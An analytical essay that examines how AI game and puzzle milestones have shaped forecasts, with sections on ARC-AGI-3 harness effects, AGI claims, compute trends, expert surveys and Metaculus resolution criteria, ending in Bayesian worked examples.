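ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's settings. The table shows the scores on the 55 private games and each run's cost to the nearest $100. "Effort" is how much private reasoning the model was set to do.

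| Effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

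The adapter made more difference than the reasoning effort setting. More reasoning usually helped a lot with the Standard harness, but with the adapter, Astra did almost as well with no reasoning as with the maximum, presumably because it no longer had to work out the rules again every turn.

The bottom row has two odd results. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as much with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to think in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. The adapter also raised the no-reasoning score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model that does no private reasoning should have none to preserve. Either compaction caused most of that gain, or some hidden reasoning remains at "none". ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two settings separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

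### Which score measures the model?

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model.

A harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving, which is a good reason to distrust harness scores in general. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game and left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what the model has seen, and use the program to plan its moves. With this harness, models that did badly alone reached about 99% on the public games, though the team also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported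 that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and credited the system's design as well as the model.

Scores on the public games are especially weak evidence. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

But OpenAI's adapter contains no strategy for these games. In July, after OpenAI published its results for Sol, Chollet ruled out harnesses custom-made for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). The adapter meets that standard. It also keeps the model from losing its earlier thoughts after each move, a handicap that no human tester had. A person who forgot every thought after each move would probably do badly too.

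The argument for the Standard harness is that a capable enough system could overcome the handicap by writing down everything it needs, since the prompt explains that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Astra often failed to do this even at maximum effort. The shared setup also makes companies' models easier to compare and lets researchers read everything a model carries forward. With the adapter, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's servers preserve.

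The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game about as efficiently as a person, because the adapter gives the model a memory but no knowledge of the games. The 62.7% score measures the narrower ability to perform well when the model can keep only its own notes. This is still useful to know because many real jobs involve handing work over through notes.

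The comparison that misled people most, which appeared in many reports, was between Astra's 99.9% with preserved reasoning and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch story had made this comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With preserved reasoning, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, which probably understates the improvement, since Sol was playing the easier public games. Astra was a big advance over Sol in both settings, but reports that mixed them credited Astra with gains that OpenAI had already shown it could get from Sol by changing two settings.

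### The November results

By November, which company was ahead depended on the harness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, where models had to rely on their own notes. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quoted ARC Prize's scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results*, which seems to list each model's best score on any harness, has Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

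GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differed by nearly 30 points, so the harness still mattered even as models improved. But the best standard score had risen from 62.7% to 79% in about ten weeks, so keeping good notes does not look like a lasting barrier.

Smaller models were still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploring a game.

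The foundation's yearly contest lets entrants build systems specially for these games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on private games, using a system that runs offline. The laboratory had won a small preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%. Since a specialised entry can score 72.56%, a high score alone is not evidence of general ability. It is better evidence when it comes from a model like Astra, which OpenAI built for many kinds of work. Even then, keeping the games private stops a company from training on those exact games, but not on large numbers of similar ones. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not.

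### Figures that changed after publication

ARC Prize and OpenAI both revised relevant numbers. The Decoder reported at the time of the March launch that ARC Prize based its human baseline on the second-best of ten first-time players. Soon afterward, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the middle player among those who finished. It also raised the maximum score a model could earn on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline.

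Both changes made a high score easier to reach. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the middle player 30 and the model 25, the old rule would give the model (20/25)² = 64% and the new rule would give it 100%. The changes made little difference while models scored under 1%, but they matter for high-scoring models. Astra would probably have done well under the old rule too, because it used about half as many actions as the middle player.

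OpenAI's revisions came in September and mostly concerned other tests. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that five figures had changed within hours. For example, the published rate at which Astra made up facts changed from 4.2% to 2%, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI later restored the 4.2% figure. An advance draft for journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort. The published post used the 99.9% from high effort, the best of the six settings. OpenAI told Fortune it made the fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates of performance. Picking the best of several runs added only about one point to the ARC-AGI-3 score, while using the adapter added 37.

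### Brockman's "AGI era"

Brockman called the release of Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model". He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived".

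ARC-AGI-3 was one of several results behind Brockman's claim that general AI had arrived, so The Next Web overstated its role when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Brockman called the benchmark saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of it, but that he also pointed to new results in mathematics, including two about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's launch post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, put the ARC-AGI-3 score beside 98% on a test of very hard mathematics and 100% on a test of hacking, and gave at least as much emphasis to Astra's skill at using a computer. Of these results, the ARC-AGI-3 score probably spread furthest, since the benchmark's name contains the word AGI.

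AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, which makes it harder to judge how much weight the score carried. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026), which puzzle games don't measure. A perfect score could therefore support Brockman's claim only indirectly, by making it more likely that Astra could learn unfamiliar jobs.

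ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

Gary Marcus, who had seen KataGo's defeats as a warning about deep learning, replied within hours in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was delighted by its notes, which tracked objects, rules and plans in a compact code it had invented. He had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of this kind. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had been able to try Astra early and sceptics had not.

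Marcus asked a fair question about robustness, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. Its games measure average-case performance on unfamiliar problems. This is a real test of flexibility, but nobody designed the games to exploit Astra's particular weaknesses. KataGo's average-case performance was also superb, but an opponent trained against it still beat it.

Marcus suggested trying Astra on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had bet on in 2024, and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. He and Brundage had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general ability. Both had therefore said in advance what would change their minds, a commitment that Brockman's statement lacked.

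The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with a long list of tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some of these tests require a machine to do ordinary jobs or make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For some tests, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on others. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Brockman's claim therefore rested largely on judgement, though it could still be correct, since Astra may have abilities that nobody had tested.

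The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is striking evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but Astra contributed less to it than the timing suggested.

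Other tests suggest that Astra's progress was uneven. According to The Next Web, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of general ability, the same as Sol, even though Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. Astra made up far fewer answers on a test of knowledge but got worse at some tasks, including reasoning over long documents. If its gain on ARC-AGI-3 had reflected an equally large gain in general ability, Astra should have scored higher than Sol on the index. However, an index can miss real improvements, especially in learning something new, which few of its tests may require.

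### Astra in Minecraft

Longer games come closer to the open-ended tasks that Marcus had in mind. In Minecraft, players gather materials, build and fight in a large world with no fixed order of play. The testing company Vals AI ran Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours, and Astra got further than any earlier AI system (Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*).

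Astra had put its most valuable late-game equipment in a chest near its bed, which set where it would reappear after dying. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed, so Astra lost that reappearance point too. It discovered the damage only later, and then spent several hours growing potatoes.

Tom's Hardware described this as a very human loss of motivation. A simpler reading is that Astra failed to make a new plan after a setback, which is a weakness whatever caused it. ARC-AGI-3 offers few chances to see this weakness because a typical human attempt at one of its games takes about seven minutes, and a player who gets into trouble can restart the level. In Minecraft, one careless decision about storage wiped out days of work. However, this was a single run, and many human players have also lost everything to a creeper.

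A low ARC-AGI-3 score could be as misleading as a high one. In July, less than two months before Astra appeared, Sol was at 7.8%. It had already finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. It had also beaten a randomly generated daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ended. Anyone who used the 7.8% score to judge how well AI could handle a new game underrated Sol.

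## Game results inside compute trends, expert surveys and forecasting questions

Forecasters have used game results directly as points on trend lines, as milestones in surveys of researchers, and as *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide the answer to a forecasting question. In each role, a peculiarity of one game can affect a forecast that seems to be about something much broader.

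### A trend line that ended at AlphaGo Zero

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated it for the largest training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months. The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero, which took more than 300,000 times as much compute. A doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

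The figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, and roughly 61 months separate AlexNet from AlphaGo Zero, which gives 3.35 months per doubling. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), OpenAI first gave 3.5 months and compared it with chips that doubled every 18 months and so improved 12-fold. The correction hardly changed the doubling time for AI training compute but made the contrast with ordinary chips look starker.

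Measurement error was also a minor problem. OpenAI aimed for compute estimates that were right within a factor of 2 or 3, and if its estimate for AlphaGo Zero was wrong by a factor of 3, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The more serious problem was that the trend depended on a Go program being typical of what came next.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run should by then have grown by

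2^(31 / 3.4) ≈ 550 times.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one in the next three years. By his figures, GPT-3 used about one and a half times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, though a larger dataset from 2022 lists GPT-3 as using less. He estimated that returning to the trend line would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The gap is even larger when measured from AlphaGo Zero.

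### Separating the AlphaGo runs from the rest

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined the same trend using 123 systems. In its data, AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master within the year and remained the largest run for almost four years. In October 2021 the language model Megatron-Turing NLG used about four times as much as AlphaGo Zero. A forecaster who drew a line between those two systems would conclude that compute doubled only every two years. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would make growth look about seven times as fast.

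Sevilla and colleagues kept the AlphaGo systems in their main analysis but gave them a trend of their own. They classed a system as "large-scale" if it used far more compute than others from around the same time. They admit that they first picked these systems out by eye and then chose a threshold to match, and that they are not confident in the division. With it, they got these doubling times:

| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
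|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Large-scale, first AlphaGo to AlphaZero | September 2015 to December 2017 | 3.0 months |
| Large-scale, after AlphaZero | December 2017 to February 2022 | 8.7 months |

The fourth row is close to OpenAI's figure and comes from only seven systems, several of them versions of AlphaGo. OpenAI had measured a real burst of growth, but DeepMind's spending on Go accounted for a good part of it.

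Sevilla and colleagues dropped AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero altogether only in an appendix, which covers systems that set a new record for compute. The trend line explained 93% of the variation without them and 66% with them. With them included, compute doubled every 8.5 months according to the appendix's table, but every year according to its text.

Sevilla and colleagues thought these runs stood out mainly because of money. Rough outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and AlphaStar at $12 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, and they suggested that media attention might have justified the expense. If so, the publicity that makes a game result a milestone also makes its budget a poor guide to other AI projects. They found no consistent trend in compute among game systems. Their best estimate was that it doubled every 4.5 months, but the uncertainty was so wide that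 it might have been shrinking.

Sevilla went on to lead the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that the compute used for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. At this rate, compute would grow by a factor of 36 to 64 in 31 months, far less than 550.

### What people inferred from the compute trend

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel reports that Greg Brockman used OpenAI's compute trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Garfinkel thought the data could just as well support the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each extra unit had produced less progress than they thought. Such fast growth would also hit financial limits sooner. He pointed out that people in other fields worry when spending rises sharply and results don't. Drug companies, for example,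 have spent exponentially more on research while the rate of new drugs has stayed about the same.

He was right that the trend could not last, and it was already ending as he wrote. But he also expected people to be underwhelmed by what AI could do when the slowdown came. GPT-3 used at most about one and a half times AlphaGo Zero's compute and could do a far wider range of things, so how researchers used the compute turned out to matter more than the next few doublings. OpenAI's post listed the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in an appendix on recent results that had needed little compute. Training AlphaGo Zero had taken nearly 20,000 times as much compute as training the original transformer.

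Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long such growth could continue and what it would reach. *On AI and Compute*, a later forum post, explains two of his markers. One is enough compute to run a human brain for 18 years, the time a person takes to grow up. The other, which he named after AlphaGo Zero, is enough for 300 years, only about four doublings more. Four doublings take 14 months at a doubling time of 3.5 months, and about 40 months at the 9.9 months reported by Sevilla and colleagues. The choice of marker therefore mattered less than the growth rate, which was itself partly a product of AlphaGo Zero.

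OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also includes Go in its measurements of how quickly researchers learned to get the same result from less compute. The compute needed to reach one standard level of image recognition halved every 17 months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute, which is a halving every four months. OpenAI noted that the faster rates came from shorter periods. The first version of a showpiece system is probably also easier to make more efficient than a method that many groups have been refining for years.

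### Game milestones in the expert surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they asked about general AI and about when 32 narrower tasks, including seven games, would become feasible. They repeated most of the questions in later rounds. The dates below are those by which the median respondent gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible.

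| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best humans | 2019 | No clear win by that date |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019, but did not use video or match the best players |
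| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Early 2023 | EfficientZero reached typical human scores in 2021, after two hours of play |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | Agent57 probably did this in 2020 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game like a novice after less than ten minutes | Late 2028 | ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest test so far |
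| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed nearly 5 million games |

Several of these milestones are harder than the matches that made the news. The survey took place a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so its Go question asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. It put Lee's lifetime total at about 50,000 games. The question was therefore about how efficiently a program learns. A forecaster who counted the milestone as met because AlphaGo Zero was superhuman would have been wrong, since AlphaGo Zero trained on about 100 times that many games.

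It takes some judgement to decide whether a milestone has been met, even when a program appears to have succeeded. When DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on 57 Atari games, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this was probably enough to resolve her survey question, about five years ahead of the median forecast. She had to consider whether the baseline matched a professional tester's performance, whether the program had used knowledge of particular games, and whether the usual 57 games could represent all Atari games. The survey also defined "feasible" generously, requiring only that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

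Overall, the experts were not far off. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a review from early 2023, counted ten milestones met by then, compared with the nine the experts had expected. Readers questioned some of the scoring and disagreed about whether a speech-recognition program had to match professional transcribers or only ordinary people. The case for counting translation as done rested on a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and one reader replied with the opinions of three friends. A game milestone looks attractive because it has a score, but the StarCraft and Atari rows show that much can still depend on the wording.

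### Did the surveys' timelines move after game results?

The main question in these surveys is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Agent57 all came out between the first two survey rounds, and the forecast date moved by one year. It moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the best-known news from games was that KataGo had lost to amateurs. This is fairly good evidence that game results did not cause the 13-year shift, but it isn't proof. The surveys could not separate the causes, good news from games might have offset disappointment elsewhere before 2022, and the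 2023 round invited researchers from more conferences.

This method cannot measure AlphaGo's own effect, because the first survey round came after the match in Seoul. The wording of the question also affects the answers a great deal. In 2016, respondents who were asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a combined estimate about 77 years later than those asked about every task. Compared with that gap, a one-year shift between surveys means very little.

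### Montezuma's Revenge as a condition for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and see the pooled result. In January 2020 it opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which journalists and researchers have often quoted as a timeline for general AI. To resolve it, one "unified" system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots.
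- It scores at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd test, in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

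In the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid where points are rare. To earn the first ones, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross a gap by rope, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, and most mistakes along the way are fatal. Before then, a program that learns by trial and error gets no sign that it is on the right track. DeepMind's first well-known Atari program, DQN, scored zero after training on it for about 38 days of playing time.

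### How earlier systems explored the rooms

One solution is to reward curiosity. In 2018 OpenAI trained an agent that earned a bonus for reaching screens it could not yet predict. The bonus faded as a screen became familiar, so the agent kept looking for new rooms and sometimes found all 24. But it trained on almost 2 billion frames of the game. The Metaculus question allows 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, so the agent used about 90 times the limit.

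Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber announced later that year, dealt with a different problem. A curious agent may find a promising place, die, and then fail to get back there. Go-Explore works like this:

1. It shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse image, so that nearly identical situations count as one place, and keeps a list of the places it has found.
2. For each place, it stores a saved state of the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console.
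3. It picks a place from the list, loads the saved state and plays random moves from there.
4. It adds any new places to the list, along with better routes to old ones.
5. After it has found high-scoring routes, it trains a network to reproduce them in a version of the game with some randomness added.

Go-Explore can load a saved state to return to the edge of what it has explored, without having to survive the route again. Critics objected that human players and robots in real buildings can't do this. Go-Explore's creators thought training could legitimately use everything a simulator offers, as long as the finished network could play without that help. They later built a version that returns to each place by playing the game.

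Saved states are a fair way to break records as long as everyone knows about them. They do not meet the terms of the Metaculus question, because reloading the emulator is not one of the game's standard controls. Go-Explore also used far more than 100 hours of play.

Two conditions set on the same games can be very different, as Agent57 shows. It probably met the survey's Atari milestone, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames on the hardest games, or about 42 years of play. DeepMind cut this to 390 million frames in 2022, but that is still about 1,800 hours of play just to beat the human baseline score.

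Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score on *Montezuma's Revenge* by February 2023 without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, but the actual best score was 43,791, which Go-Explore had reached before the question opened. Forecasters had extrapolated from a rapid rise in scores. That rise stopped when researchers moved on to other problems, and laboratories had largely lost interest in the game by the time the question opened.

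### Why the median slipped and then came forward

The table shows how the median date for "weakly general AI" has changed, using stored copies of Metaculus pages. It also includes a stronger question. The conditions for that question, listed in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges but no Atari game. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the page.

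| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median for the weaker question moved 18 months later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all underestimated AI progress over nearly the same period. Reading the median as a timeline could therefore wrongly suggest that forecasters had become less impressed with AI.

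A median date like this moves later as time passes, even without bad news. In January 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Suppose someone held that view and by June 2026 had learned only that the question was still open. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 40% of it was on dates that had already passed. Half of the remaining 60% falls before about March 2029, which becomes the new median. The actual median in June 2026 was nine months earlier, so the news overall had made forecasters more optimistic, even though the published date had moved later.

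The game clause is the best candidate for explaining why the question stayed open while language models improved so much. From October 2025 to June 2026, the weaker question's median moved eight months later while the stronger question's moved four months earlier, which is hard to explain by general doubt about AI. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari condition remained. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, also names the game as the obstacle and calls the question more or less settled "in spirit" since 2020. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game and the word "unified", although that market was supposed to resolve based on the opinion of industry experts.

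Forecasts about the game alone moved later in the same way. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* was that AI would learn the game in under 30 minutes by July 2025. By August 2025, the median had moved to February 2026. Both times, success seemed six or seven months away. Only about 60 people made these forecasts, so they are weak evidence of what the 1,700 forecasters on the main question thought.

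Metaculus also lets users list the factors driving a forecast, but these lists weren't much help. In October 2025, the most popular factors under Anthony's question were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at art school in Vienna.

Other requirements could keep the question open even without the game condition. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent contest. The SAT condition is a bigger obstacle if read strictly, because companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore get every answer right and still not qualify. Mollick's view that only one condition remained assumes that whoever resolves the question will be lenient about the training data.

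Some forecasters have defended the game clause as the part that keeps the question from being a list of written exams. Until the summer of 2026 it did test something language models were bad at. The best of them scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and the blogger who tested Operator found that it struggled with spatial relationships. Someone who bet "no" in 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* may therefore have doubted that a general model could learn from a screen, or may have guessed that nobody would bother to test one. The survey of researchers made such guesses irrelevant by asking when a task would be feasible, whereas Metaculus requires someone to test the system and announce the result.

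The game can't be the main reason for the move from June 2028 to September 2027, because this time the forecast for the stronger question also moved, by more than two years. Forecasters had probably become more optimistic about AI in general.

Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, used a format that depends less on whether anyone attempts a particular game. At the start of the year she made separate forecasts for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If nobody attempts one of the games, she loses only one of ten data points.

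### Pauses, Astra and the question's status

Unlike the earlier programs, language models can take several seconds to choose a move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in that time a skull will roll into the explorer unless someone pauses the game. Joey Krug's run of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included pauses, so it is unclear whether the 100 hours covers the paused time.

If a model acts four times per second of game time and the game pauses for ten seconds before each action, 100 hours of play would take about 4,000 wall-clock hours. The condition specifies the "equivalent" of real-time play, which seems to mean time inside the game. Earlier programs ran the game much faster than normal, and it would be odd to count their hours in game time and a language model's in wall-clock time. On this reading, pauses alone would not disqualify a run, but they do make it a restricted demonstration, because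 a human player has to think while the skull is moving.

Walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* have been online for decades, so a language model may have read the layout of all 24 rooms before it starts playing. The condition was meant to require a system that learns the game by playing it. Even a run that fully meets this condition satisfies only one of the four conditions, and the same system would still need to pass a proper Turing test and resolve the SAT problem in some way.

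The latest Metaculus listing still showed the question as open, with a median of September 2027 and a 25% point of 23 September 2026. Forecasters probably entered most of those predictions before Astra came out at the start of September 2026, because if they had been reacting to Astra later that autumn, a quarter of the probability would have been on dates that had already passed.

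## How far a milestone should move a forecast

In each of these cases, later evidence corrected at least one popular conclusion. "Too high" means people came to expect more of AI than the evidence supported, and "too low" means they came to expect less.

| Case | What the headline left out | Broad conclusion | Later finding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | Six games against one opponent, and no rematch | Machines were catching up with the human mind | The method carried over only to similar board games | Too high |
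| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | Little about the game, but "a decade early" rested on a few casual remarks | General AI was near, or the match had nothing to do with it | Similar methods helped in mathematics, but most general progress came from language models | Both |
| Go programs after AlphaGo | Nobody had trained an opponent specifically to beat them | Nobody could beat them | An amateur with a known trick beat one in 14 games out of 15 | Too high |
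| AlphaStar beats two professionals, January 2019 | A view of the whole map, bursts of speed, one race and one map | AI was now better than people at StarCraft | Under tighter limits it fell short of the best players | Too high |
| OpenAI Five beats OG, April 2019 | 17 heroes out of 117 | Future AI could be made hard to subvert | One team beat it ten times in a row | Too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move | AI could not yet handle unfamiliar games | Two changed settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games | Too low |
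| Shin Jin-seo beats KataGo, July 2026 | A two-stone head start | People had caught up at Go | Shin said he could not win on even terms | Too low |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | A harness that kept its reasoning, unlike the one behind Sol's 7.8% | General AI had arrived | Astra did about a fifth of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard | Probably too high |

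In most of these cases, leaving out the condition made the news more dramatic, whichever side won. A reader who discounts good news about AI would correct some of these errors and make others worse.

People also tended to draw conclusions that went beyond what a match had measured, such as conclusions about minds from Deep Blue's chess games. With AlphaStar, even the claim about StarCraft itself was wrong, because the program and its opponents had not played on equal terms.

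AlphaGo fits the pattern of distorted forecasts least well. It played full Go, and the headline claim that a program could beat the best humans has held up for ten years. OpenAI Five doesn't fit neatly either, because some people overrated its robustness while others underrated what it showed about computing power. The same match can make forecasts too high or too low, depending on which conclusion someone draws.

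Five of the eight errors are overestimates, but we can't estimate from this how often people overrate milestones. People rarely write about cases where everyone drew the right conclusion, so those cases rarely end up in a table like this.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that general AI, under some fixed definition, will arrive within ten years. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then a program wins at a game the forecaster had named in advance. The forecaster thinks a win by now had an 80% chance if general AI is that near and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 40 = 2, so the odds double to 0.5 and the probability becomes 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%.

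If the two chances had been 99% and 90%, the ratio would have been 1.1 and the probability would have risen only to about 22%. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are illustrative.

| What happens | Chance if general AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program wins at the named game | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| It wins, but nearly everyone expected it to | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
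| It wins at a narrowed version of the game | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Some program wins at one or more of ten games | 97% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A general model succeeds at tasks that nobody trained it for | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| The program fails at the named game | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 8% |

The second row covers Deep Blue, if Seirawan was right that faster machines were bound to win eventually. It also covers AlphaStar, because such a result came only nine months earlier than a small group of respondents had expected on average.

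Narrowing a task makes success more likely whether or not general AI is near. The chance of success in each case moves towards 100%, so the ratio of the two chances moves towards 1.

The fourth row covers the choice of game. Laboratories pick games that suit their methods, and failed attempts get much less publicity. Suppose each of ten games has a 30% chance of being mastered if general AI is near and a 15% chance if it isn't. For any single game named in advance, the likelihood ratio is 2. But the chance that at least one of the ten is mastered is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% if general AI is near and 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80% if it isn't, so the ratio is only 1.2. Someone who hears only about the mastered game, and treats it as if it had been named in advance, will update too far.

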